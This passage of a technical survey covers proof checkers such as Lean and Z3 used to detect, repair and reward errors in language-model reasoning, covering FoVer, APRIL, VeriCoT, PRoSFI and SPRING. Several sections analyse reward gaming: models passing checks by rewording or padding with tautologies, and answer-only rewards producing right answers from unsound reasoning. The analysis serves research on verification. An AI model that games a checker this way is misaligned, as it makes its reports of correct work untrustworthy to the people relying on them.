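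Lean had accepted 40.8% of these attempts, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 59.2% of the time. The smallest model, with 395 million parameters, did slightly worse at its default setting (58.6%). The main system, which combines two larger models, reached 87.8%. Its 8-billion-parameter model gives a quick verdict. If that model accepts the proof, a 4-billion-parameter model copies the proof out and inserts the messages it predicts Lean would give. The system accepts a proof only if both models do.

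One of the printed examples shows what such a model has to know. The theorem is that if 3/2/3 = x/10, then x = 5. The attempted proof first establishes that 3/2/3 = 1/2 and then tries to substitute this into the equation. This is fine in ordinary mathematics, but it fails in Lean:

1. The theorem is about real numbers, but the attempt does not specify a type of number for its new fact, so Lean assumes natural numbers.
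2. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 3/2 is 1, 1/3 is 0, and 1/2 is also 0. The new fact is true, but it amounts to 0 = 0.
3. The equation contains no natural-number version of 3/2/3, so Lean finds nothing to replace and reports an error.

The 4-billion-parameter model correctly predicted an error at that line. A good mathematician who did not know Lean would probably have accepted this proof, so detecting errors in Lean depends partly on knowing Lean.

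The same model judged faulty proofs less accurately than good ones, accepting 260 (26%) of a sample of 1,002 invalid attempts. Still, it and its partner are about as small as the specialised provers that did badly on FormalRewardBench. The two tests use different proofs, but the comparison fits the suggestion by Ulusan and colleagues that a model's training matters more than its size.

### FoVer labels each step

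A checker can also label each step of a solution. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used such labels to train process reward models, which score every step. In their method, FoVer, a language model solves a formal problem step by step, and Z3 or Isabelle marks each step as correct or incorrect.

In the paper's example, the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the model has to decide whether C follows. Its solution has two steps:

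1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

Z3 tests each step by refutation, as in the Socrates example. Step 1 is correct because B cannot be false when A → B and A are true. Step 2 is wrong because C can be false when A and B are true. The model should have cited B → C. Its final answer is still right because C follows from the three premises.

Kamoi and colleagues collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong. Half of the steps came from logic problems that Z3 checked, and the other half from proofs about school-level word problems that Isabelle checked. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions. The researchers then trained the same models to label steps as correct or incorrect.

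The training examples were formal, but the models improved on ordinary mathematical writing too. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads, in which people have marked the first wrong step. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

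| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Telling correct steps from wrong ones (ProcessBench) | 67.4% → 77.3% | 75.9% → 85.8% |
| Choosing among seven answers, mathematics | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
| Choosing among seven answers, logic | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Choosing among seven answers, natural language inference | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |

In the last three tests, a language model wrote seven solutions to each question, and the trained model chose the one whose weakest step had the highest score. Most of the gains on these tests were much smaller. Better detection can help here only if the seven solutions include both right and wrong answers. Even then, a solution with a faulty step may have the right answer.

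Formal training also lowered the Llama model's score for a harmless rounding step from 1.00 to 0.68. The solution needed a whole number between 4.2 and 5.444…, and the step rounded the upper bound to 5.44, which could not affect the answer.

### Harder mistakes by stronger models

Better scores on ProcessBench may not carry over to mistakes by stronger models. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. When asked to find the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench, a specialised 72-billion-parameter model scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7.

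These scores are the harmonic mean of two success rates, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without, so the score is low if either rate is low. Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for guessing, but this is too high when the model has to name the right step. The solutions average about nine steps, so a model that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise named a random step would be right on 50% of the correct solutions but only about 5% of the faulty ones, for a score of about 10.

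Weak models scored badly mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, Gemini claimed an equation held for every input but proved it for only one. The human graders objected, but the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for detecting false statements by language models, distinguishes natural errors, which models make while doing a task, from synthetic ones, which are created for the test. It warns that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. ProcessBench and FoVer both use natural errors. FormalRewardBench mostly uses inserted errors, although its misleading comments are attached to real failed proofs.

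The difference can be very large, at least for small models. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by a note that the step was wrong and then the correct step. To test a model, they gave it a solution that stopped just after an error and checked whether the next line it wrote noted the mistake.

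On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors made by a version of the model without the special training. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 on multiplication were 83% and 20%. Unrealistic inserted errors do not seem to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 real multiplication mistakes, they reproduced at least 95% of the real mistakes exactly. They think the gap arises because a model makes mistakes where the context makes the wrong step seem right, whereas an inserted error can appear anywhere.

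*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a smaller gap for database queries. When checks relied on a language model's judgement, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The 70–90% figure overstates how well the checks detected errors, because the system also withheld a third or more of the same answers before errors were planted in them.

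Nobody appears to have measured the gap for FormalRewardBench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on the pairs with real failed proofs and between 46% and 60% on the three categories with inserted Lean errors, but with only 50 pairs in each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The benchmark may also leave out some common mistakes. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of advanced algebra in Lean, lists wrongly guessed lemma names among the errors that models actually make. Lean reports these as unknown names, and Ulusan and colleagues wanted to avoid similar errors, such as undefined variables, as too obvious. But when a made-up lemma name is plausible, the error is obvious only to someone who knows the library well.

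For formal proofs, researchers can let models attempt the problems and have the checker label the results, as Milikic and colleagues did, so they don't need to insert errors.

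## Repairing errors with the checker's feedback

A proof checker can report a model's errors, but the model has to fix them. Researchers call this "self-correction", a term they also use when a model rereads its own answer without help.

### From no feedback to a full diagnostic

A short repair printed by Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a paper from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, shows how much the amount of help can vary. The theorem is that if √(19 + 3y) = 7, then y = 10. The model sensibly planned to square both sides, but its Lean proof cited a lemma called Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff, which does not exist. Feedback on this attempt could take four forms:

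| Feedback | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, since the prompt only asks it to reconsider |
| Verdict | The proof is wrong |
| Location | The error is on line 13, at the name of the lemma |
| Full diagnostic | Lean has no lemma of that name; the message also lists the facts proved so far and what remained to be proved |

The model got the full diagnostic and replaced the made-up name with a real lemma, Real.sq_sqrt. Without feedback, it would have had to detect that the plausible-looking name was made up. A bare verdict would not have shown whether the plan or the details were wrong, and the model might have discarded a good plan.

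Intrinsic self-correction is revision without outside information. An experiment can accidentally use outside information, even when the prompts contain none, by stopping the loop as soon as the answer matches the answer key. The model then can't change a right answer to a wrong one, which can raise its score.

### Why resampling is the control

A repair loop gives a model several attempts, which helps even if the feedback is useless. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, five independent attempts produce at least one success 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and a proof checker can pick out the success. A five-round repair loop therefore has to beat 41% before anyone can credit the feedback. A score of 35% would be more than triple the single-attempt rate but still worse than five independent attempts.

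The calculation assumes that the model has the same 10% chance of solving every problem on each attempt. At the other extreme, the model might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case five attempts would still solve only 10%. Real collections of problems lie between these extremes, so researchers have to run the control rather than calculate its result.

Researchers comparing repair with fresh attempts have to decide whether to give both methods the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute. Five rounds of repair usually take more compute than five fresh attempts, because each repair prompt contains the failed attempts and the error messages. Some systems, such as LogicTrack, mix the two methods by pairing a new attempt at a step with a description of the error.

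### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, ran this control with GPT-4. They used three kinds of problem for which a simple program can check any answer:

- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- **Graph colouring.** Colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour.
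- **Blocksworld.** Plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks. A variant, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words, so that an action might be called "succumb" and require "pain".

They avoided multiple-choice questions because these make repair trivial. A model that never repeats a rejected answer must eventually reach the right one.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query and tried again if it found a fault. In the other feedback conditions, a program judged the solution and reported either the verdict alone, the first error or every error. All loops ran for up to 15 rounds. For the control, the researchers sent GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. Each figure is the percentage of 100 problems solved.

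| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program: verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program: all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-critique did worse than a single attempt on three of the four problem types, mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. It therefore kept trying after finding good solutions and ended with worse ones. In a separate test of its judgement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans.

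GPT-4's written criticisms were unreliable too. When it criticised graph colourings, it often cited connections that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out correctly that an expression equals 24 and then marked it wrong.

Results improved on all four problem types when a program judged the answers, but on three of them, fresh attempts worked about as well as giving the model feedback. Fresh attempts also used fewer tokens each, since the prompt never grows. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. Choosing the most common of 15 answers, which needs no judge, brought almost no improvement over a single attempt.

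Their own results contain a large exception, though. In Blocksworld, telling GPT-4 its first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% it reached with 25 fresh attempts. With 100 problems, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The same kind of feedback had no effect in Mystery Blocksworld, where the logic is the same but the words are misleading. Feedback seems to have helped only when GPT-4 was competent enough in the subject to use it.

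The figures also show why the control needs to be run rather than calculated. If all graph-colouring problems had been equally hard, a 16% success rate per attempt would have given 93% over 15 attempts, but the actual figure was 40%.

### Revision without feedback in 2026

Models newer than GPT-4 still change right answers to wrong ones when they revise without feedback. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider, without being told whether the first answer was right. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations).

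Whether revision pays depends on three numbers: the accuracy a of the first answers, the share r of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the share h of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × r − a × h

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B first got 230 of 1,319 problems right. On revision it repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35.0%) and spoiled 44 of its 230 right ones (19.1%), for a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. But a model that started at 90% and had the same two rates would lose about 14 points (0.1 × 0.350 − 0.9 × 0.191 ≈ −0.14). At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 65%, so better models would need to be much more selective about which answers they change.

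Llama's gain probably overstates how much reconsidering helps. The model solves most GSM8K problems in ordinary tests, so a first score of 17% suggests that something about the set-up spoiled many of the first answers. Another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning in about half of its first attempts on GSM8K. A second pass then gives the model more tokens to finish its reasoning, so its score can improve even if it doesn't notice a mistake.

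The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models using BoolQ, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request lowered it the least, while firm instructions to switch answers caused more errors than they fixed.

In the formula, a reliable checker sets h to zero, because the loop stops at the first right answer. This alone makes repair with a checker much safer than having the model reconsider its answers without one, even if the checker's messages don't help the model.

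### Eight rounds with Lean against eight fresh attempts

Gupta and colleagues ran the resampling control in Lean, on the olympiad-style problems of miniF2F. Each model got either eight independent attempts or eight successive turns with Lean's error messages. The winner depended on the model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, solved considerably more problems with feedback.
- Qwen3-8B, a small general model with little knowledge of Lean, did marginally better with fresh attempts.
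- DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised prover, solved many problems on its first turn but hardly any more after that. When it received an error message, it often replied with incoherent text.

The prover was trained mainly on single-turn examples, so a conversation about a failed proof was unlike most of its training data. This suggests that using feedback is a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it writes proofs well.

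A small model can also learn this skill. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on 120,000 complete proofs. This version solved 38.9% of the problems in eight turns and did better when given eight fresh attempts instead. They then trained it to write an outline and fill in the gaps over several turns, and finally added 27,000 examples of errors with their corrections. The resulting model solved 50.4% in eight turns.

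That rose to 58.6% when the researchers cut the prompt down to the problem, the latest attempt and Lean's feedback on it. With this shorter prompt, eight turns scored higher than 32 fresh attempts by any version of the model. The earlier failures had apparently distracted the model, which may also help explain the GPT-4 results, since those prompts contained every previous attempt.

Some of these later successes are not repairs, because the model had learned to submit an unfinished outline on purpose. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted filled gaps separately from fixes of real errors. The error examples clearly increased the number of real fixes. With 32 generations per problem, the best approach combined both methods in four independent runs of eight turns each and solved 68.9% of the problems.

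### APRIL's 260,000 damaged proofs

Examples of failed proofs with their corrections are scarce, because libraries keep only the finished proofs. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made such examples by damaging correct proofs. Their dataset, APRIL, contains 260,125 broken versions of 39,492 proofs, each with Lean's error message, the state of the proof at the point of failure and an explanation written by a language model. They damaged the proofs in four ways:

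- **Theorem** (154,870 examples). They replaced one cited theorem with a similar one that does not fit.
- **Tactic** (62,150). They swapped one to three tactics for related ones, such as a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic for one that handles only linear arithmetic.
- **Line** (18,319). They deleted a line and had DeepSeek-V3 fill it in, keeping the result if it failed.
- **Multi-line** (24,786). They did the same with everything after a certain line, up to half of the proof.

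They then trained three models on these examples and tested the models on 1,835 damaged proofs of other theorems. Each model got one attempt per proof, and a repair counted if Lean accepted it. The table shows the percentage of proofs repaired before and after training.

| Damage | Qwen3-4B | Kimina-Prover 8B | Goedel-Prover-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 0.5 → 26.8 | 7.9 → 34.1 | 12.7 → 36.8 |
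| Tactic | 1.8 → 39.7 | 17.3 → 38.9 | 19.6 → 41.7 |
| Line | 2.5 → 16.0 | 14.5 → 18.5 | 20.0 → 18.5 |
| Multi-line | 0.0 → 13.2 | 13.9 → 14.6 | 19.4 → 20.8 |
| All | 1.1 → 27.4 | 11.1 → 31.9 | 15.5 → 34.6 |

The headline result is the rise from 1.1% to 27.4% for Qwen3-4B, a small general model. This puts it level with an untrained Goedel prover eight times its size, which repaired 26.8%. (The paper's text gives 13.5% as the highest score on line errors. Its own results table has higher ones, including 28.5% for the large Goedel prover.)

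Training helped the two specialised provers a great deal with swapped theorems and tactics, but hardly at all with line and multi-line errors. Goedel 8B repaired 40 of the 200 line errors before training and 37 after. Of the 144 multi-line errors, it repaired 28 before training and 30 after, while Kimina went from 20 to 21.

One reason may be that the training set contains many fewer line and multi-line errors. But a swapped theorem is also easy to fix by swapping it back, and a model trained on 148,000 such swaps may learn to look for the one name that does not belong. Line and multi-line errors come from a language model that was trying to complete the proof, so they are closer to the mistakes that provers make. The gains are thus largest on the most artificial errors, which fits the concern, raised by tests of error detection, that results on inserted errors may not carry over to natural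 ones.

APRIL lacks a resampling control, which would measure how often each model proves the same theorem from scratch in one attempt, without seeing the damaged proof. This matters because a model can ignore the proof it is supposed to repair. In an abandoned experiment, Wang and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover another prover's failed attempts, and it typically wrote a new proof from the beginning. But they also cite Seed-Prover, a 2025 system for which refinement with Lean's messages was 32 to 128 times as efficient as independent attempts.

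They also asked whether explaining an error helps a model fix it. Qwen3-4B repaired 31.2% of the proofs when trained only on repairs, and 27.4% when also trained to write explanations. However, the explanations helped another model. DeepSeek repaired 4% of the proofs with explanations from the untrained Qwen and 29% with explanations from the trained one.

### Does more computing explain the gains?

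Larger models with access to Lean improve much more, but they also use far more computing. *CAM-Bench* consists of 778 textbook exercises in applied mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved 44.0% of them when it worked as an agent, with up to 40 turns, a search tool and the ability to run Lean on parts of a proof. In a simpler setting that allowed each model up to 32 attempts, GPT-5.4 solved 11.7%, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 19.7%.

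The agent used more computing than the models in the simpler setting. It used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, roughly three to eight times as many as the 0.26 to 0.70 million those models used.

GPT-5.4's results at smaller budgets give an idea of what three doublings are worth:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

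No doubling added more than 2.6 points, and the last added 1.2. Even if three more doublings each added 2.6 points, the score would reach about 19%, far below 44%. The extra tokens alone therefore probably don't explain the gain.

The source of the agent's advantage is unclear, because the paper describes the 32 attempts as independent in one place and as a series of repairs in another, with Lean's error messages included in each retry prompt. If the second description is right, both settings had feedback, and the agent's advantage came from being able to search the library, test small pieces and choose its next step.

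Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), compared ways of using GPT-5.3 Codex with Lean on 26 programming tasks. Each task required a program and a proof that it meets its specification. The model solved 12 tasks (46.2%) with up to five rounds of repair. It solved 18 (69.2%) with a scaffold that splits a theorem into smaller claims, proves them separately, combines the results, and uses a "proof reviser" to decide whether to continue with an approach.

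For a function that joins two lists, for example, the scaffold split the theorem into three claims: the result has the right length, its first part matches the first list, and the rest matches the second. The simple repair loop failed on this task.

The repair loop made 159 calls to the model and cost $18.85, while the scaffold made 3,231 calls and cost $132.69. The six extra solutions therefore cost about $19 each, compared with $1.57 each for the first twelve. Both systems received Lean's feedback, so the comparison tests how to use feedback, not whether it helps. Tan describes a control with independent attempts but doesn't report results for one.

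Earlier versions of the scaffold come closer to a fair test of feedback:

| Version | Tasks solved (of 26) | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple splitting, no strong repair loop | 7 | 4,204 | $58 |
| Simple splitting with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $98 |
| Repeated splitting | 11 | 5,962 | $102 |
| Repeated splitting, larger budget | 15 | 8,775 | $154 |

Adding repair doubled the number of solved tasks with only 18% more calls, though it raised the cost by 69%. The third version cost slightly more than the second but solved three fewer tasks.

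Access to Lean's tools did not guarantee an improvement either. When the model in the simple repair loop could also query Lean and search its library, it solved only 6 tasks and made about a third as many calls as before. On 30 tasks from a real cryptography library, the full scaffold solved 2, while the simple loop solved 3 without tools and 5 with them. The gain on the 26 tasks may be specific to short programs that split neatly into parts.

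### More chains pass, but few more answers are right

A Lean proof that passes is a proof of the stated theorem, however the model arrived at it. When a model reasons in ordinary language, it can also get a rejected chain of reasoning accepted by changing how it writes, without fixing the reasoning. VeriCoT's self-reflection experiment can help distinguish real repairs from changes in wording because its questions have known answers. When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the steps, VeriCoT's formulas for them, the premises it had added, the errors it had found and Z3's results, then had the model rewrite the chain once.

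| | Chains that passed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |

The pass rate rose by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. Some of this difference is expected, because many rejected chains already had the right answer and needed only better reasoning. On ProofWriter, 94% of the chains that passed on the first try had the right answer, but the published figures imply that only about 78% of those that passed after revision did. Chains that failed both times were right 50% of the time, so a pass after revision is still evidence of a right answer, but it is weaker evidence once the model has seen why its chain was rejected. Chains that passed after revision were right more often in tax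 law (about 84%) and biomedicine (about 93%), though each figure is based on fewer than 40 chains.

The effect is clearer in a version of VeriCoT that doesn't search for premises. After one revision, its pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 3.3% to 30.7%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.4%. In this version, a step that states a fact from the source or from common sense only has to be consistent with the rest. The model can therefore pass by writing out its assumptions as separate steps, which makes the reasoning more explicit but not more correct.

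Feng and colleagues did not run the resampling control. If every ProofWriter chain had the same 45.2% chance of passing, one fresh attempt at each failed question would have added about 25 points, compared with the 15 gained with feedback. The same calculation gives 13 points for tax law and 19 for biomedicine, also more than the actual gains. The graph-colouring results show that such calculations can be far too optimistic, so fresh attempts may well have done worse. But the experiment does not show whether feedback helped more than a second try would have.

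### Corrections, missing premises and better wording

The three repaired chains that Feng and colleagues print, one for each type of failure, show how different successful repairs can be.

The revised chain about the mouse and the rabbit corrects the error by dropping the false claim about eating relationships and keeping the rest.

In the tax example, the model removed its harmless remark about jurisdiction, so the new chain passes because it is less cautious.

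In the example about connexin hemichannels, the repair hides the conflict in the source without resolving it. The revised chain is based on one particular type of hemichannel, Cx43. Its premises still limit all hemichannels to molecules of at most 1,000 daltons, but they also include the claims that Cx43 is a hemichannel, that it lets macromolecules through, and that every macromolecule weighs more than 1,000 daltons. These premises and the chain's conclusion, that a Cx43 channel exists, can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. Z3 finds no contradiction because no formula requires macromolecules to exist.

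Explanation-Refiner's repairs vary in the same way. In the photo album example, the model added an obvious premise, and in the bartender example it mostly made the wording consistent, so neither repair corrected a mistake in the everyday sense.

By a rough estimate, most of GPT-4's repairs added an obvious premise or got around a problem with the translation or the proof. Camburu and colleagues found an error rate of about 20% for entailment pairs. If that rate also holds for the 100 e-SNLI items on which GPT-4 ran the loop, about 20 of the explanations contained a real mistake. GPT-4 repaired 48, so even if it fixed every real mistake, about 28 of its repairs were of this kind.

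Supplying a missing premise is still useful because it lets a reader see and question what the argument assumes. Cases where only the wording changed are doubtful, and resampling could help identify them. Some explanations may pass just because a later round translated them better. Running the translation and proof search ten more times on each original explanation would show how many of the 48 needed no rewriting.

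## Training on the checker's verdicts

In a repair loop, a checker's verdicts change what the model writes next without changing the model itself. Developers can also use the verdicts for training. FoVer and APRIL turn them into labelled training examples. In reinforcement learning, the verdict serves as the reward. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

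Training a model on a checker's verdicts can change what the score measures, because training reinforces anything that makes steps pass, even if the reasoning is no better. For example, a model trained on VeriCoT's verdicts could raise its pass rate just by never writing "might", which VeriCoT cannot translate.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The usual alternative is to reward right answers, but this also has a serious problem. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on 769 ProverQA puzzles. They left out puzzles whose answer is "uncertain", so every statement was either true or false.

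Rewarding only the final answer and its format raised the share of right answers on hard puzzles from 46.0% to 91.3%. But the share with both a right answer and sound reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%, so about three quarters of the right answers after training came with flawed reasoning. In one puzzle, the model established that Alvaro was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing goals. It then concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which sounds natural but doesn't follow from anything in the puzzle.

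### A format between English and Lean

Chen and colleagues' own method, PRoSFI, rewards the steps as well. The model first reasons in English and then lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry has a label, the premises or earlier steps it relies on, a conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a logical rule. One of the printed answers has two entries:

1. Hattie has moral courage, and everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles. So Hattie stands up for her principles.
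2. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. With step 1, it follows that she gains community respect.

A program turns each entry into a small problem for a prover such as Z3, which tests whether the listed statements imply the conclusion. The model writes formulas but no proofs, and it doesn't have to translate the premises because the puzzle supplies their formulas. A step may rely on at most four statements, which stops the model from citing the whole puzzle and leaving all the reasoning to the prover.

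An answer earns 1.0 if it is right and every step passes, 0.3 if it is right but some step fails, 0.1 if it is wrong but in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues also tried having the model write Lean proofs, with the same rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model rarely writes Lean that compiles, so it earned the full reward on only 13.8% of hard puzzles. The proofs that did compile were typically a single call to "simp", a general-purpose tactic. Such a proof can show that the answer is right, but it has little to do with the reasoning the model wrote down.

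The table shows the results on the hard puzzles and on a still harder set made for the study.

| Training | Hard: right answers | Hard: right and sound | Harder set: right answers | Harder set: right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

According to the paper's text, training on Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with training on answers, but its table shows both declines only on the harder set. Either way, training on Lean proofs did far worse than PRoSFI on soundness.

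A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. This is better than reusing the prover that gave the rewards, but Chen and colleagues checked only 20 of its judgements by hand. They found the model accurate but slightly too strict. Of the ten PRoSFI answers in that sample, five contained an invalid deduction, more than a soundness rate of 76% would suggest. But ten answers is a small sample, and some may have come from the harder set.

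The comparison also varies both the reward and the output format. PRoSFI's format lists small steps with their sources, which might improve reasoning by itself. Chen and colleagues report no run that uses this format but rewards only the answer.

### Valid steps that get nowhere

A step can pass the checker and still contribute nothing. For example, "Alice lives in House 1, 2 or 3" is true in any puzzle with three houses. If the reward depended on the share of valid steps, a model could increase its reward by padding its reasoning with such statements. PRoSFI gives no extra reward for padding because it requires every step to pass, but it doesn't discourage padding either.

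Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, propose a remedy called SPRING, which rewards steps that add something new. One of their examples is a puzzle about three houses in a row. Alice, Bob and Carol live in one house each, and each has a different pet (cat, dog or fish) and a different drink (tea, coffee or juice). There are six clues:

1. The cat's house is the next one to the right of Alice's.
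2. Bob is the tea drinker.
3. Tea is the drink in House 2.
4. The fish belongs to Carol.
5. Whoever has the dog drinks coffee.
6. Coffee is not Bob's drink.

Let D be the general rules of the puzzle (one person, pet and drink per house, with no repeats), C the clues, and P the steps accepted so far. Z3 then classifies a new step s as follows:

- **Valid:** s is consistent with the rules and clues and follows from them (D ∪ C ⊨ s).
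- **Tautological:** s follows from the rules alone (D ⊨ s).
- **Contradictory:** s cannot be true together with D, C and P.
- **Novel:** s is valid but not tautological, is not equivalent to a clue, and does not follow from the rules and the accepted steps (D ∪ P ⊭ s).

Suppose a model writes these steps in order:

| Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in House 2 | Valid and novel | Follows from clues 2 and 3 |
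| Alice lives in House 1, 2 or 3 | Tautological | True whatever the clues are |
| Carol owns the fish | Valid, not novel | Repeats clue 4 |
| Alice lives in House 1 | Valid and novel | Clue 1 rules out House 3, and Bob has House 2 |
| Carol lives in House 3 | Valid, not novel | No other house is left |
| Bob owns the cat | Valid and novel | Follows from clue 1, now that Alice is in House 1 |
| Bob drinks coffee | Contradictory | Conflicts with clue 6 |

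Deducing Carol's house is a sensible step that many people would write down. It earns no novelty credit because it only combines earlier steps with the rules, and a novel step has to use the clues.

The definition also rewards lucky guesses. If a model opened with "Carol drinks juice", Z3 would classify the step as valid and novel because it follows from the clues as a whole, even though a reader would need several steps to see why. PRoSFI requires the model to name the statements behind each step, so an unsupported leap like this would fail.

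### What the novelty reward adds

SPRING's reward combines the final answer (0.60), readable output (0.25) and a process score. The process score rewards novel steps and steps that agree with the final answer, and penalizes contradictions. A wrong answer halves the process score. If the novelty and agreement scores run from 0 to 1, a right answer with no process credit earns 0.85 and a wrong answer with flawless steps earns at most 0.60, so good steps can't make up for a wrong answer.

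Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 logic grid puzzles from ZebraLogic and tested them on 700 others. The table gives the share they solved completely. "Answers only" is the better of two runs that rewarded only readable output and the right solution.

| Model | Answers only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
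| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Without the novelty reward, three of the four models did worse when trained with solver feedback than when trained on answers alone. Qwen3-4B-Thinking took an average of 35 steps to solve a puzzle without the reward and 22 with it. On puzzles it failed to solve, it contradicted itself 6.8 times per 100 steps without the reward and 0.5 times with it.

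These results are consistent with the worry about padding but don't test it directly, because even without novelty, SPRING rewards agreement with the answer and avoiding contradictions rather than valid steps as such. A direct test would reward every valid step and count how many were empty.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in SPRING. The model translates the clues itself, and Z3 checks the steps against that translation, so steps that follow from a misread clue count as valid. In the largest group of wrong answers, 84 of them, Z3 found the formulas consistent, although each puzzle has only one solution.

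### Proof-R1 traces the answer back to the premises

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proof-R1, a method that has the model write a complete proof of its chosen answer. It uses almost the same step format as PRoSFI but gives each step its own reward. A malformed step earns 0, and a well-formed step whose conclusion doesn't follow earns 0.1. If the conclusion follows but the step misnames its rule or makes no progress (it is a tautology, repeats a conclusion or restates a premise), it earns 0.3. A step that passes every check earns 1.0.

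Proof-R1 also keeps errors from spreading by letting each step rely only on the premises and on earlier steps that passed. In one puzzle, Jayceon has no raw talent, and he either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. The untrained model concluded that he is not dedicated and used this to reach a wrong answer. Proof-R1's checker rejects that conclusion and also rejects the next step for relying on it. The trained model concluded that Jayceon is dedicated and got the answer right.

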